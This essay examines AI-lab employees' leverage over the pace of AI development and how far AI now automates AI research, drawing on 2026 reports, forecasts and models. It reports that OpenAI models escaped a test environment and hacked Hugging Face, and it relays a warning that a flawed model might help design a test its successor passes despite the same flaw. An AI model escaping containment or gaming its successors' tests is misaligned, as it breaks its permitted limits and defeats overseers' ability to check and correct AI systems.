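In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down. One version of the website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

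Many executives signed the statement, so it was hardly a revolt. Even so, some employees seem to have feared attention. On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to a copy of the list made that day by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement. But the debate had already changed a week earlier, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, so the statement can't explain that pause. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that many signatories wanted the option to slow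 down later rather than an immediate pause.

A single resignation, Coxon's from Anthropic in September 2026, attracted far more public attention. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Antonin reports that the post received more than 115 million views. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that some employees then urged executives to pause development. Within days, Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress.

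Coxon's influence came from publicity, since Anthropic could presumably find another pre-training researcher. David Shor, a pollster quoted in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, found that AI's importance to American voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Coxon may have brought forward a reaction that was already likely, because the Hugging Face breach and years of campaigning had made the public more receptive.

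Later resignations may attract less attention. Zvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and admitted that such departures had become "something of a cliché". An employee who expects to have the same effect as Coxon is probably generalizing from an exceptional case.

### What weakens employees' leverage

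Employees lose leverage when their employer can replace them or do without them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers after accusing them of leaking information about looped transformers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the accusations now seem to be false. Companies may find it easier to do without safety researchers than without the engineers who train their best models, which would leave the people most likely to protest with the least leverage.

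Shares give employees a reason to keep quiet and stay. Coxon gave up his equity two months before he would have received it. For most colleagues, leaving becomes more expensive as the company's value rises. Isaac and Conger report that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public. An employee whose savings depend on the share price also has less reason to support a slowdown. But someone who has already sold enough shares can more easily afford to quit.

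Competition between employers makes AI researchers' threats to leave more credible, because a skilled researcher can quickly find another well-paid job. But it also limits what leaving achieves. Andrej Karpathy went from OpenAI to Anthropic, while Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to found AI start-ups. Moves like these weaken one company but may not reduce the total amount of AI research.

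Employees also disagree with each other. Mint cites more than two dozen sources who described divisions at OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 over whether to continue developing the most advanced models. If only a small minority would strike, or if colleagues who disagree with them can do their work, management can wait out the strike.

Automation could eventually make it easy for AI companies to ignore even a united workforce. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and 80,000 Hours tells employees of frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon". If they are right, a researcher who stays quiet now to build influence may have less of it by the time she wants to use it.

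## Does human talent still matter when AI does part of the research?

Human talent still matters in AI research because people still decide what to study and which results to believe, even though AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments. Researchers who make these decisions well may become more valuable as the rest of the work gets cheaper. Their advantage would end if AI learned to make those decisions too, and forecasts of when that might happen differ widely.

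### Tool, worker or replacement

AI can contribute to research in three ways. As a tool, it raises each person's output, for example by helping a programmer find mistakes faster. As a worker, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) does some tasks while people do the rest. As a full replacement, AI does every task at least as well and as cheaply as people, so adding a researcher helps no more than adding the computing power to run another agent.

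If AI does only some of the tasks, the people who do the rest can become more valuable. Suppose a research project has ten tasks that each take a researcher one week. If agents do nine of them almost instantly, she finishes a project every week instead of every ten weeks, and her employer would lose ten times as many projects if she left. Once agents can do the tenth task too, the employer no longer needs her.

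This doesn't mean every researcher gains. Ten such researchers once finished one project a week between them, and with agents each could finish one a week. But if the company has enough compute for only two projects a week, it needs only two of the researchers. It would presumably keep those who choose the best projects.

Karthik Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a ceiling on what a fixed number of people can achieve with AI. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and there is unlimited compute to run it, research output can rise to at most

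(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people would produce alone. Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, as in the ten-task example, the ceiling is 2 when AI can do half of the tasks and 10 when it can do 90%. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceilings are about 6 and 370. Real gains would be smaller because compute is limited.

### What the developers measure

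In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from an Epoch AI scale that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy), as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3 by August, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area.

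A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, so Anthropic's own model was rating its own contribution. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could allow an independent check.

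AI's share of the work is also not a measure of how much it speeds up research. If the 26% refers to working time and agents cut people's time on those tasks to zero, people would still have to do the other 74%. Research would then be at most 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74), unless AI sped up the remaining work too. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

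OpenAI instead measures how long its agents work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, though an hour of agent time may achieve much less or much more than an hour of a person's time. The company says it now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

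OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but researchers had much more compute than in 2025, so agents may not explain all of the increase.

Staff surveys suggest larger gains, but they are weak evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. A broader survey of technical workers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.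 METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

### An independent test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could complete a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments, and internet access. It could not look up the answers because the papers were still unpublished. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

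The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the original researchers', then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though neither paper met their own standard for success.

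Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The test covers only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and they had spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. A skilled researcher might have got much more out of the same agents by telling them when to start again.

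Agents do far better when a fixed score shows whether they are improving. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. An open-ended research question has no such score, so someone has to judge whether the work is going well.

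### The apple-picking model

Agents may quickly make all the improvements they are capable of and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them with robots that pick apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People pick more slowly but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left is

h × e^(−p − a) + (1 − h) × e^(−p),

where h is the share of apples within the robots' reach, p is the picking effort of people and a is that of robots. Each effort is the money spent multiplied by how quickly that money finds apples. As a grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second doesn't change, because robots cannot reach the high apples.

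Suppose a tree has 100 apples, people pick 10% of the remaining apples each month, and robots can reach only 40 of them. The robots quickly pick those 40, which would have taken people almost five months. Running the robots again adds nothing, so people go back to picking at their 10% monthly rate, starting with 6 of the 60 high apples. The robots have saved those five months or so, but they have not permanently raised the rate at which people pick.

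In this model, a company should spend first on agents, which are cheaper, and then spend all further money on people until a better AI model arrives. Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that agents in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm as much as a person could in about a week to a month.

In a public contest to train a small language model, GPT-2, as quickly as possible, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, a training method invented by humans, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two improvements from AI systems saved only about 1% each, but the code was already highly optimised by then, so these results may understate what AI systems can do on less optimised code.

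The model leaves out some ways AI could have a more lasting effect. Agents also make people faster, and a human discovery can lead to new improvements that agents are able to find. Frequent releases of stronger models could also turn separate jumps into smooth progress. If each generation of agents improved the next by more than the previous generation had, the process could continue without people. Whether that happens depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered.

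### How strong is the feedback?

Better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI, a process often called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers or the amount of compute. In their model, this happens if

return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1.

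The first factor is the return to research discussed earlier, which they put at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the feedback to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

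The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still uncertain. If research effort has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff survey suggests, each point added about 9%, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, 4.5 points add only about 47%, and each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

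This result is very sensitive to the assumptions. The fourfold gain applies to people's output, but research also needs compute. If staff account for 30% of research spending and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and compute is 1, the fourfold gain raises research effort by only about 2.6% per point. But Epoch AI's higher estimate of algorithmic progress would slightly more than double the return to research and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the original estimate of 9% would exceed.

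The effect could also have increased recently, which the 9% average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. One sign of growth is OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

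Shortages of data or of compute for experiments could still stop an acceleration. AI might also improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, but slowly at others. Two of the nine researchers behind the model say in a note published by METR that the evidence for any of these limits is not overwhelming.

Tadepalli's calibration is also inconclusive. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires that AI take over more research tasks fast enough, and that the compute it uses on those it already does fall fast enough. He ran simulations with many plausible values for the uncertain quantities, and 49% of the simulations produced an acceleration. The rate of efficiency gains mattered most. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains produced an acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

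*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the feedback from AI helping to improve AI can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can also occur without it. Observers may therefore be unable to tell from the pace of progress alone whether the feedback is self-amplifying. This matters for talent allocation. If the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, AI companies need more people or compute to keep up their pace. If it is strong enough, progress would accelerate even if nobody else joined the field.

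### Automated safety research

Agents can also do some safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-based agents studied how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

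The comparison favours the agents, because two people working a normal week work only about 80 hours in total. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that companies release. Still, the agents designed every experiment themselves.

This might not end the shortage of experienced safety supervisors described earlier. Agents would relieve the shortage if a senior researcher could direct agents doing the work of ten juniors in the time she now spends on two. They would make it worse if she had to check ten times as many results just as carefully. And if organisations used agents instead of hiring juniors, fewer people would gain the experience they need to become supervisors.

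Safety research also needs particularly careful checking because the agents doing it may be unsafe. Anthropic warns that rare faults in a model's goals could become more common as models build their successors. A model with such a fault might, for instance, help design a test that its successor passes despite having the same fault.

Agents speed up capabilities research too, so their effect on the balance between safety and capabilities depends on how companies use them. According to Raj, about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety in one week of July 2026, but the share was about 12% for research done by AI. This suggests that Anthropic's automated research focused more on safety than the rest of its research did. But safety work can take a lot of people's time without needing much compute, so these shares are a poor measure of total effort.

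### Which skills gain value

The skills most likely to gain value are choosing problems, judging which results to trust, and knowing when to abandon an approach. Anthropic calls these "research taste" and judgment, and says people are better at them than AI for now. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at much the same things. People who mainly write routine code or run experiments designed by others have less of an advantage.

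AI may be catching up in judgment as well. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for a model from November 2025. But in 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time. Current models therefore seem more useful for catching researchers' mistakes than for improving on their good decisions.

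Checking AI's work may be only a temporary source of jobs. Code review is now a bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company already uses Claude to review every proposed change. In a test on past code, Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on Anthropic's website.

### Will today's students arrive in time?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a student who began a four-year degree in 2026 would be halfway through. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. Forecasters in an August 2025 METR study were more cautious about a related question. Experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which counts both computing power and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records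 of prediction, gave 8%.

A student who expects rapid automation may still have reason to finish her training. Suppose she sees a 50% chance that AI will fully replace researchers before she graduates and a 50% chance that people will still do some essential tasks. In the second case, her work would be three times as valuable as it would be today. On average, it would be worth 1.5 times as much as today, assuming she is among those whose judgment companies still need.

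Beginners may also find it harder to develop that judgment. Junior researchers often learn by doing small tasks and asking colleagues for help, but agents are taking over those tasks and answering those questions. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers fix experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee described each favour that people now ask of Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration". If companies hire fewer beginners as a result, they could run short of experienced researchers they still need.

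### Who chooses the direction

Automation could give the people who allocate compute more influence over AI's direction. Suppose a company's researchers propose ten large experiments a month and it has enough compute for five. If agents help them propose 100, the company can still run only five, so its managers reject 95% of the ideas instead of half. Anthropic says its staff already have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that such choices will still depend on persuasion and office politics, which are much harder to automate than programming.

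Influence could also concentrate in fewer companies. Anthropic expects that continued gains could let an organisation of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if AI progress accelerated, even a small technical lead could become a large difference in power. The people who direct research at the leading company would then affect AI far more than they do today, and the choices of most other researchers would matter less.

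But agents can also help people outside the leading companies. Many university groups could afford the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent, and it paid for engineering that they might otherwise have had to hire someone to do. A small group could test an unusual idea without first persuading a company to assign staff to it. The group would still need access to a capable model, and enough compute if the idea works only at a large scale.
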